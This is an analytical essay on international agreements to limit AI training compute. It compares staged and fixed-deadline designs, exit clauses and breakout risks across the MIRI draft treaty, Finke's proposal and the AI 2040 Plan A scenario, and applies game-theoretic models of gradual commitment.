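# Staged versus Fixed-Deadline Commitments in AI Compute Agreements

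## What a compute agreement limits, and how stages, dates and exits differ

A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit the compute they hold, build or use for AI training. Compute, short for computing power, means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Researchers have proposed such agreements because they fear that more capable AI could escape human control, help malicious people build weapons or unsettle relations between the great powers. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely.

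States that accept a limit still have to decide how it takes effect and how a party may leave. In a staged agreement, the parties complete each stage's obligations before the next stage begins, and at a review point between stages each party decides whether to continue. In a fixed-deadline agreement, the parties must meet each obligation by a calendar date, whatever they think of the agreement by then.

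### Why compute is the usual target

Developers make AI systems out of data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for governing compute on this difference. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them, so outsiders can usually find the site. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, data-centre chips made by the US company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Inspectors can count chips and look up the speed of each type, but they cannot measure a research team's talent this way.

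The supply chain is also narrow. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. These shares date from the early 2020s and may not last. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was trying to build its own chip industry but was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A second supply chain would make it harder to count new chips as they leave the factory.

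Limiting compute also has weaknesses. Satellite images show most data centres, but some could be underground, and images can't show which programs run inside. A trained model needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run, so a limit on compute constrains training much more than use. This is one reason most proposals focus on training.

### What a limit can apply to

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of chips a party holds. Since chips differ in speed, drafters count them in units of a standard chip, usually the H100, so a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. Scher and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at monitored sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists a related option, among other measures: a quota on the production of new chips.

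An agreement can also limit the construction of data centres. Building takes time, which gives the other parties some warning, though less than one might expect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites data in which the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows twelve months.

The third possibility is a ceiling on the operations a developer uses for one training run. These are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ FLOPS as a typical proposed threshold for clusters and 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical initial ceiling for runs. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOPS would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. With half the chips, it would need about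 56 hours. A cap on chips therefore slows a large run but does not prevent it, unless the agreement also limits what the chips may do.

Conversely, a ceiling on training runs does not stop a party from buying more chips, so a party may respect the ceiling for years and end up able to exceed it faster than before. The ceiling also becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the ceiling regularly, and they point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's thresholds without full approval by Parliament. States may be reluctant to give a panel that power over their own programmes. If they are, they will have to renegotiate the ceiling themselves, and a review point is an obvious occasion to do so.

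### Breakout and the time to answer it

Holding back is risky for a party if its rival does not do the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading and a following AI power. It assumes that each country prefers mutual restraint to a race, but would gain most by advancing while the other waits. Breakout means acting on that incentive by resuming forbidden development, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before others can respond.

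A party that prepares before defecting can gain a longer lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which devices attached to the chips enforce the rules. A party that has secretly learned to get around these devices can use its chips freely from the day it defects, while the other side still has to work out how to free its own chips after discovering the defection.

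The response window is the time a party has to respond to a breakout before it loses its strategic position. For a leader that has paused while a follower secretly advances, Gan calculates the window by subtracting the time the leader needs to restart from the time the follower needs to catch up. If catching up takes ten months and restarting takes two, inspectors have eight months to detect the advance.

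A timely response to cheating deters a rival only if the rival expects it. A commitment is credible when others expect a party to keep it because doing so will still be in that party's interest when the time comes. Suppose a government has threatened to restart development if it catches the other side cheating. Restarting would bring back the expense and dangers of the race, so the government may prefer not to do it. In Gan's model, the threat is credible only if the strategic position the government would recover is worth more to it than the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. The same test applies to a promise to meet a deadline and to a promise to continue after a stage that went badly for one party.

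### What triggers an obligation, and what leaving costs

Drafters can decide separately what triggers the next obligation and how hard it is to leave the agreement. The next obligation may fall due when the parties have completed a stage or when a date arrives. A reserved exit, which is a written right to leave at a review point without breaching the agreement, makes leaving easy, while penalties that continue after the agreement has ended make it hard.

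The table shows the four combinations for a hypothetical obligation. Two states have each promised to cut their unmonitored chips (those outside the sites that inspectors may enter) by 20%.

| | Leaving is cheap | Leaving is costly |
|---|---|---|
| **A completed stage triggers the cut** | The cut falls due once inspectors have confirmed both inventories, and at that point either state may leave without breach. | The cut falls due once inspectors have confirmed both inventories, and a state that leaves cannot buy foreign chips for five years. |
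| **A date triggers the cut** | The cut falls due on 1 January 2030, but either state may leave without breach at a review in the preceding December. | The cut falls due on 1 January 2030, and a state that misses the date or leaves cannot buy foreign chips for five years. |

The combination at the bottom right is a binding timetable, a series of fixed deadlines whose breach has consequences beyond the end of the agreement. People who argue about staged and fixed-deadline agreements mostly have in mind this combination and the one at the top left, but the other two are also possible. Finke, for example, combines a date with a fairly easy exit by recommending a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for resuming development, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Evidence about deadlines therefore does not settle how hard leaving should be. If a treaty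 sets dates but lets members leave freely, the dates may contribute little to its collapse.

Both choices are also less clear-cut in practice than in the table. Somebody has to certify that a stage is complete, and if certification needs the consent of both states, either can delay the next stage by disputing an inventory. Drafters can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for completing the stage. How much a party loses by leaving may depend less on the agreement's text than on that party's power. Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips, and concludes that a great power would then have only minor material reasons to comply and would do so mainly to protect its reputation.

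### The default at a review point

Drafters must also decide what happens at a review point if the parties do nothing. Under one rule, the agreement lapses unless they renew it. Finke discusses a version in which a fixed term ends with a conference where the signatories vote on an extension. The rule is easy to verify and has good precedents. However, developers who expect the vote to fail can spend the term preparing for a fast start afterwards, and everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to lobby. Under the opposite rule, the agreement continues unless a party leaves. This keeps undecided governments in and requires any government that wants to leave to announce it and take the blame.

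In an agreement between many states, the default can determine whether the limits survive a deadlock. It matters less between two states, because the agreement usually ends anyway if one leaves, but it still determines which of them has to act. In either case, the parties also need to settle whether a state that declines the next stage is released from the limits it has already accepted. In the invented example, a state that refuses the 20% cut might still have to give inspectors access to its inventory, or it might be free to send them home.

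Drafters who want an easy exit from a treaty need to include an exit clause, because the default rules are restrictive. Finke quotes them from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Articles 54 and 56, a party to a treaty without an exit clause may leave only if all the parties consent, if they evidently meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

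An exit clause usually contains a notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the obligations. Finke recommends four months, which matches the fastest data-centre construction to date, so that signatories who see an outsider start to build would be free in time to stay ahead of it. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in 2010. A longer notice period gives the remaining parties more time to prepare, but it does not protect them against a secret breakout, which comes without announcement.

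Snapback is a rule that quickly restores earlier penalties, without a new agreement, when a party breaks its obligations. If a state had won relief from export controls on chips by opening its data centres to inspectors, the controls would return if it shut them out. A party that uses a reserved exit breaks no obligation, so snapback does not apply unless the drafters extend it to departures. Leaving would then also bring back the earlier penalties.

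### The case for each design

Supporters of a reserved exit argue that it makes governments more willing to join. Finke expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views in other fields, and therefore to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. An agreement that leaves them too little freedom also makes violation more likely. Stages also let governments begin small. A government that may stop after the first stage risks only what it gives up in that stage, so it can admit inspectors or accept a modest cut before it trusts the other side, and then watch how the other side behaves. But a government may refuse to take irreversible steps, such as dismantling chips or revealing sites, if it knows its rival could leave after the next review.

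The main argument for binding dates is that they keep parties from waiting for each other to act. If every obligation depends on the one before, each party can insist that the other move first, and the agreement may never get beyond its opening stage. A date obliges both to move together, and a penalty for missing it gives each a reason to expect that the other will. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes a related argument in proposing a global framework built on rule-enforcing devices for chips. It argues that if even the most powerful states could not easily abandon the agreement, its guarantees would extend into the future and smaller states could trust what stronger ones promise. The paper acknowledges that such a regime would have significant potential for abuse, and it presupposes that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that doubt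 AI could be that dangerous may decline to sign. Those that do sign are bound by the date even if inspectors cannot yet see what the other side has done.

Part of this disagreement is about whether agreements fail more often because governments will not join them or because members put off what they promised, which is a factual question. It cannot be observed directly for compute, since no compute agreement between states is in force. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US-China talks on AI cover testing practices and incident alerts. The available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from draft agreements, formal theories of gradual commitment, models of a pause under growing compute, laboratory experiments on step-by-step cooperation, the record of arms and environmental treaties, technical studies of inspection,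 and the fate of earlier AI pledges. The models give exact answers, but the modeller chooses the inputs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control in the model. Treaties show how governments behave, but with missiles and industrial chemicals instead of chips. The earlier pledges do concern AI, but few of them required a state to give up anything comparable to a fifth of its unmonitored chips.

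## What the draft AI agreements say about stages, dates and exit

Three published proposals are detailed enough to compare. Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a full agreement of fifteen articles with a commentary. Finke assumes a limit on training compute much like theirs, and asks when the signatories should loosen it and how one of them could leave. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, with more than a dozen supplements on how this could work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation known for the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, released it in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

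| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the next step** | Growing political will, then a joint US-Chinese decision | Conditions that a new body proposes and the parties accept | A joint US-Chinese decision to raise or hold a ceiling on AI capabilities |
| **Fixed dates** | None for the stages; a review conference every three years | A five-year term, which the parties may extend by two years | The years belong to the story and bind nobody |
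| **How a party leaves** | In extraordinary events, after 12 months' notice | In extraordinary events, after 4 months' notice | By breaking the deal |
| **What happens to its compute** | The leaver gives it up or disables it | No special duty on the leaver | Both sides destroy the data centres built under the deal and fall back on agreed reserves |

### What triggers the next step

Only the MIRI proposal begins with stages. An appendix describes six of them, which the authors call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

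In the first stage, the US and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration promising to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both governments start to track chips and AI research, publish limited figures and pay for early work on verification. In the second stage, they open secure channels between senior officials and exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose and capabilities of the most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the location and capacity of data centres. Algorithms and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay secret. Each government also warns the other before a very large training run.

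In the third stage, the two governments negotiate the full set of limits while their experts test ways of checking what chips are doing. The limits, which take effect in the fourth stage, include a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the transfer of chips to monitored sites, controls on chip production and a ban on some AI research. In the fifth stage, states work out how to build superintelligence safely, and in the sixth they build it.

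The sequence doesn't limit compute until the fourth stage, where almost every provision is a limit. The ceiling is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the agreement would allow. By the fourth stage, each government will have learned whether the other reports honestly, but not whether the other would give up a valuable training run. The early stages build trust while requiring little, so they provide only weak evidence about what happens when the agreement requires a lot.

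The appendix also does not specify how the parties would know that a stage was complete. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more substantial steps as political will increases, but that prediction gives inspectors no test to apply. They defend the approach by arguing that arms control has usually developed this way, and that governments can act now even though they would not yet accept the full agreement.

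Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for relaxing the limits once they are in force, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI. They leave the details to later debate, which Finke takes up by judging possible conditions on accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of importance. An accurate condition tracks whether the dangers have really fallen, even when companies that want to train larger models work hard to satisfy it on paper. A condition should also leave governments enough sovereignty to change their minds and be clear enough that no one doubts whether it has been met. A successful precedent counts in its favor. Finke's ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared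 nuclear war in the 1960s.

No condition does well on all four. Finke rates a date low on accuracy because the danger may be just as great when the date arrives. Progress in safety research rates high on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke considers asking a council of experts, requiring that well-paid testers fail to get harmful output from a capable system, and requiring that researchers can fully explain such a system's outputs. A period without AI incidents would be easier to check, but anyone opposed to relaxing the limits could cause an incident to prevent it, and a clean record under the limits is poor evidence of safety without them.

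Finke would apply the compute ceiling from the start and settle the conditions for raising it later. The proposal follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed themselves to research before they could agree on measures, but it does not delay the ceiling itself because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. A new organisation would draft the conditions during the first five years, informed by how safety research fares under the ceiling. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to accept them, so the organisation could not impose conditions that governments find too lax or too strict.

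In Plan A, the ceiling applies to what AI systems can do. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial summary by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips, of which the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%, and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can enter. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Once these controls are in place, both governments raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, until AI systems match the most gifted people. They hold it there while those systems help to solve alignment.

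Each increase therefore depends on verification already working, as in a staged agreement. But Plan A doesn't list obligations that, once met, entitle the parties to a higher ceiling. The parties aim to go as fast as they safely can, and they have to agree each time on what is safe.

### Whether the dates bind anyone

Plan A resembles a timetable. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's notes to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the US president decides in 2028 or 2029 to seek a deal. In Alexander's summary, the two countries speed up AI training in the early 2030s and pause in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

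The AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* (2026) describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its events depend on conditions, and the years it gives are not obligations. The pause begins when AI systems reach the level of the most gifted people. Governments hand over ultimate control of things such as nuclear weapons only when they are very certain that the systems are aligned, which the project guesses could be around 2040. Alexander writes that superintelligence arrives soon afterwards "just for narrative flow". He thinks people should give the aligned systems until 2100 if they need that long to be sure of the next step.

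Alexander gives three reasons for finishing the slowdown within a decade or two. First, agreements between rivals tend to collapse eventually. Second, a state that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of its chips could, by the project's estimate, use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a few scattered supercomputers could eventually train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not find them all. Plan A therefore has a rough time limit, but it comes from estimates of how long the deal can work, and a party that misses it does not breach the agreement.

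One of the scenario's co-authors doubts that duration is a good measure at all. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five years spent on the right safety research, with AI systems advanced enough to help, could reduce the danger more than a ten-year halt at a low level of capability. But a fixed term is much easier to verify than the quality of research, which is the difficulty Finke ran into.

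Of the three proposals, Finke's comes closest to setting a deadline. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties have accepted conditions for relaxing the ceiling or have agreed to a two-year extension. This default favours any signatory that wants the ceiling to disappear, because it need only reject the conditions and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement is enough if unanimity proves too hard to reach.

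The MIRI agreement has the opposite default. Its duration is unlimited, and an amendment needs the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country can block a relaxation. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. The parties hold a review conference every three years, but the conference doesn't give them a right to leave, so it lacks the main feature of a review point.

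The same rule makes the limits hard to tighten. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical agency can lower a training threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Delay matters because better algorithms let developers do more under the same ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. They hope to stop this trend by banning some research. If the ban failed and the council was deadlocked for two years, developers could do under the old ceiling what would have taken about nine times as much compute two years earlier.

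The agreement sets its tightest deadlines for dealing with suspected cheating. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the council calls an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines would work with any design for the limits, so a staged agreement could adopt them without change.

### How a party leaves

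Article XV of the MIRI agreement allows a party to withdraw, with 12 months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, the party must help the technical agency and the council's members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must surrender or permanently disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, along with equipment such as machines for making advanced chips. If Anyone Builds It, a website that shares its name with a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, carries a shorter version of the article with the same terms, except that an international agency supervises the dismantling alone. The longer draft also gives the United States and China a direct part in it.

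If a member leaves and there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence, the others may take what the agreement calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on data centres. The parties promise in advance not to treat such actions as acts of aggression.

The proposal combines staged entry with a high barrier to exit. Before the fourth stage, a government can leave and lose little except the secrecy of what it has already reported, but after that stage, a government that leaves lawfully loses all the compute it would need for a serious AI programme. The decision to enter the fourth stage is therefore the crucial one, and a cautious government has good reason to stay in the third, where it receives the other side's reports and keeps its freedom. Scher and colleagues accept this barrier because they fear that one country's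 departure could start a race in which others follow. They note that the duties on a departing state go beyond what they readily found in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties.

They also admit that such barriers are hard to make effective, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions. Article XV creates a further difficulty because it imposes its year of dismantling on a state that announces its departure. A government that intends to race would do better to cheat in secret or stop complying overnight than to announce that it is leaving. Making lawful exit harder makes these alternatives more attractive, unless the other parties can detect and punish them.

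The agreement is hardest to enforce against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The council must approve an inspection of a suspected site by consensus, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its intelligence services and, in the end, on protective actions, which a party may take before the council has reviewed them. Against a nuclear-armed power, this amounts to a threat of sabotage or attack, which a government might well hesitate to carry out. Article XV is therefore a more credible commitment against a small state than against either founder.

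Finke's four-month notice period is meant instead to free the signatories before an outsider can overtake them. Finke considers a state that was far behind until it bought enough chips for a training run at the agreed ceiling. He assumes that such a run takes about as much compute as one US data centre contributes to a frontier training run, so the signatories can wait only as long as it takes to build one such centre. Finke therefore takes the notice period from the fastest construction to date.

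If the signatories notice the building site a month late, or spend a month arguing about it, the agreement will still bind them for a month after the outsider's data centre opens. They would regain some of that time because the outsider still has to train its model. Finke adds that the calculation assumes construction times will not change. It also assumes that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. With good tracking of chip sales, they would see the threat earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

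Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of disputes over withdrawals from earlier treaties. Under the 12 months' notice that Scher and colleagues propose, signatories facing the same outsider could remain bound for eight months after its data centre opened. Scher and colleagues would respond to the outsider with export controls and sanctions and, if those failed, protective actions, rather than release members from the limits. Their longer notice period makes sense only if those measures work.

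### What happens to the compute

The MIRI agreement lets owners keep their chips and use them for permitted purposes, mainly running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this shortens the time a country would need for a breakout. If the parties instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of current AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

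The paper describes three stronger arrangements for parties that find Article XV too weak. US and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut the centres down. States could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Or factories could build a lock into every new chip, so that it works only while several parties keep renewing their approval. If a state left, the others would stop renewing, and its chips would stop working.

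Unlike the year of dismantling, the lock does not depend on the departing party's cooperation, so it would make the threat of losing compute much more credible, even against a great power. But chips made before the scheme would have no lock, and a party could withhold its approval for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Scher and colleagues leave all three arrangements out of their draft, which they say sticks to minimal methods of deterrence.

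Plan A's design centres on compute that the other side can reach. *Five counterintuitive insights* explains why the plan would allow so many data centres during a slowdown. AI can improve through better algorithms or more compute, and chips are much easier than ideas to keep from a secret project. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. But if the deal collapses, the new compute would speed up the race that follows. The post calls this "dry tinder" and warns that the outcome could be worse than if the slowdown had never happened.

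The proposal is to put new US data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, the United States could not defend its centres in Mongolia against China, so it would destroy them as it left, and China would do the same in Canada. Both would then return to reserves of compute in "cold storage", set aside in proportion to their strength before the deal. The co-author thinks centres further from the rival would be more dangerous, because the owner might fight for them or neither side might bother to destroy them.

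If all this worked, a party that left would lose the compute it had gained under the deal but keep roughly its original position relative to its rival, so it would have little to gain from breaking out. The arrangement also gives a government some assurance before it joins, since even a complete failure should leave it no weaker than before. One of the authors puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years at about 50%, and *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal, or forcing its members to act, at around 20%. Both figures are personal judgements, but they imply that for Plan A the terms of a collapse matter more than the detection of cheating.

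Destroying data centres may not fully restore the old balance, however, because it does not erase what people have learned in the meantime. Plan A would make research public so that regulators and outside experts could follow it. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that 38% of progress would leak to secret projects in usable form, compared with 7% if guards isolated the researchers from the outside world. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred tightly restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That approach would leave less compute to destroy or to race with if the agreement ended. Which approach is safer depends on how far better algorithms can replace chips, and the commenter's estimate is no firmer than the co-author's.

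A more basic objection is that the power to destroy compute could be used for other purposes. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines that China comes to depend less on AI chips than the United States does. China might then gain from ending the deal, because the destruction would hurt the United States more. An unstable leader might also end it for no good reason. Under nuclear deterrence, radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI breakout had begun. Governments might therefore expect the other side to misuse the threat and hesitate to use it for its intended purpose.

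The stakes would also grow over time. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in Plan A roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. Destroying most data centres then would be a disaster for both the country that ordered it and its rival. This would strongly discourage leaving, but it would also make a threat to leave over a modest violation hard to believe.

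### Who decides, and who would sign

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A describes how the parties could ruin each other's compute but not how they would settle a disagreement before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that it may be able to build AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but US regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic argues that states make agreements to avoid such bargaining, and would not put their economies at risk without knowing how disputes would be resolved.

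One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better structure. The author also argued that mutual transparency and the threat to compute would together improve on the present situation, even if governments had to settle each case as it arose. The critic answered that the missing structure would keep governments from signing. A senior official in Beijing or Washington would see the danger from AI as diffuse and uncertain, but a rival's new power over the economy as definite.

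The reply is fair as a comparison with having no agreement, but a deadlock requires a default, and the reply does not provide one. The MIRI agreement provides one by limiting developers above 10²² FLOP to training techniques on a list that the technical agency maintains. The United States and China can each veto the agency's decisions. A new method of continual learning would stay forbidden in large training runs until it was on the list. China might resent that result, but both governments would know about it before they signed. However, either country could hold up a harmless technique indefinitely, which Plan A's looser bargaining at least allows the parties to avoid.

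Procedures would not resolve a conflict over relative power. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Washington is likely to reject a deal for the same reasons. If the deal instead preserved a decisive US lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Even perfect inspections would not settle how the two countries should divide the gains, and either might reconsider once the other began to benefit more.

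The scenario predicts that China would agree because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China sees itself this way, given a US lead of perhaps eight months and China's strength in batteries, robots and electricity. A co-author of the scenario replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally wants one more. This is plausible, but it supports Friedman's point as much as it answers the objection. Both countries have to want an agreement at the same time, and a ten-year agreement has to survive changes in which of them is ahead.

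All three proposals avoid this difficulty by assuming governments that are more worried or wiser than today's. Scher and colleagues state that neither the United States nor China was concerned enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. Finke assumes a fear comparable to that of nuclear war, and Plan A deliberately assumes that the United States makes only good choices. The proposals can therefore show how an exit clause would work among willing governments, but they provide little evidence on whether it would persuade reluctant ones to agree.

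Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now favours a smaller first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match the rules. One measure they list would require companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. The United States could repeal such a rule without breaching a treaty, so it would risk less than by signing a full agreement, and China would see a real restriction before it had to accept one. The main risk is that China declines. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause on its own might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo is more hopeful because he thinks Chinese progress largely builds on US progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China.

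## What theories of gradual commitment predict

A government that restricts its own companies first, as Kokotajlo proposes, is betting that its rival will match the step and that both will then go further. Economists and political scientists have studied such bets with game theory, the mathematical analysis of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models concern charities, tariffs, disarmament and climate, but the problem has the same form, in that each party benefits from the other's restraint but gives something up by restraining itself.

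### Why small steps help

Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) credits the book with a fundamental influence on game theory. Schelling imagined two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives as much. Whoever pays first risks paying alone, so they may never agree. If they split the sum into many small payments, each can test the other while risking little, and stop at the first default. The remaining payments give both a reason to keep their promise. Schelling also advised rivals to settle minor matters for practice before tackling a major one.

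He applied the same logic to threats. Few governments will believe a donor that threatens to end all aid over a small misuse of funds, but a donor can credibly threaten to cut aid slightly after each misuse. For a compute agreement, this favours a series of modest penalties over one enormous one.

In a hypothetical example, two rival states each aim to cut their compute by 60 percentage points. For each point a state cuts, it loses 2 units of value and its rival gains 3. If both reach the goal, each loses 120 and gains 180, for a net gain of 60. If only one cuts, it loses 120 and its rival gains 180. With a single deadline for all 60 points, a state is therefore 120 units better off if it cheats, whatever its rival does.

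Now suppose they cut in six equal steps of ten points. On each step, a state loses 20 by cutting and gains 30 from its rival's cut, for a net gain of 10. The two states act at the same moment, each learns after every step whether the other complied, and cheating ends cooperation for good. Neither can reverse a cut. There is no discounting, so a gain several steps away counts as much as a gain today. A state whose rival cheats now loses 20 on that step instead of 120.

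### The last-stage problem

At every step a cheat saves the same 20, but the later gains it puts at risk run out.

| Step | Saved by cheating | Later gains forfeited, if the remaining steps would have gone ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 |

A state that cheats at the sixth and last step forfeits no later gains, so neither state will make that cut. Both can foresee this, so cheating at the fifth step forfeits nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. If both governments think this far ahead, the agreement fails before either has cut anything. Experiments are needed to test whether people actually reason this way.

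Setting a date for each step, without a penalty for missing it, does not change the payoffs in the table. A state that misses the deadline still saves 20 and forfeits the same later gains. Dates can help governments coordinate, however, and they make it obvious when one of them has defaulted.

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) analyses partners who take turns contributing to a project and cannot recover their contributions. They may leave the project unfinished even when completing it would benefit them jointly. According to *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002), the partners in this model contribute nothing if neither would want to complete the project alone.

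Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, each partner may contribute any amount in any period, and the partners can essentially complete the project if they have similar preferences, enough periods and enough patience. The model allows for a bonus on completion, which gives the partners a reason to make the last contribution. Without a bonus, a known final period causes the same unravelling as in the six steps.

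### Repairing the six steps

The two states could add a continuing benefit, such as access to foreign data centres, that a state would lose by cheating. If this benefit is worth at least 20, neither state would gain by cheating at the sixth step. A state that cheated at the fifth step would lose both the benefit and the net gain from the sixth step, at least 30 in total, and one that cheated earlier would lose more.

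Cooperation can itself create reasons to keep cooperating. Chisik (1998) models trade deals in which companies specialise and build capacity to serve a particular partner. These investments make breaking the deal more expensive, so governments can start with modest tariff cuts and deepen them later. States that came to rely on each other's chips or data centres might find an agreement easier to keep for the same reason. But if the dependence is lopsided, it gives one side leverage instead of restraining both.

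The states could instead attach a penalty of at least 20 to each missed date. Both would then complete each step, even if neither trusted the other to complete the later ones. If they did trust each other to do so, a penalty of 20 on the sixth step and 10 on the fifth would be enough, because missing an earlier step already puts enough at risk. A single deadline for all 60 points would require a penalty of at least 120.

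At the last step, neither state can punish the other by withholding future cuts, so the penalty has to come from somewhere else. A deposit with a third party would work if that party were willing to release it to the victim. A promise to impose sanctions would work only if whoever made it would still benefit from imposing them after a violation. Dividing the cuts into stages reduces the penalty the states need, but they still need someone to impose it.

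The parties can also avoid having a last step. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, two parties can raise their level of cooperation in any period but can never lower it. A party can therefore punish cheating only by withholding further increases, so the parties must always leave some increase to withhold. They move gradually towards full cooperation but never quite reach it.

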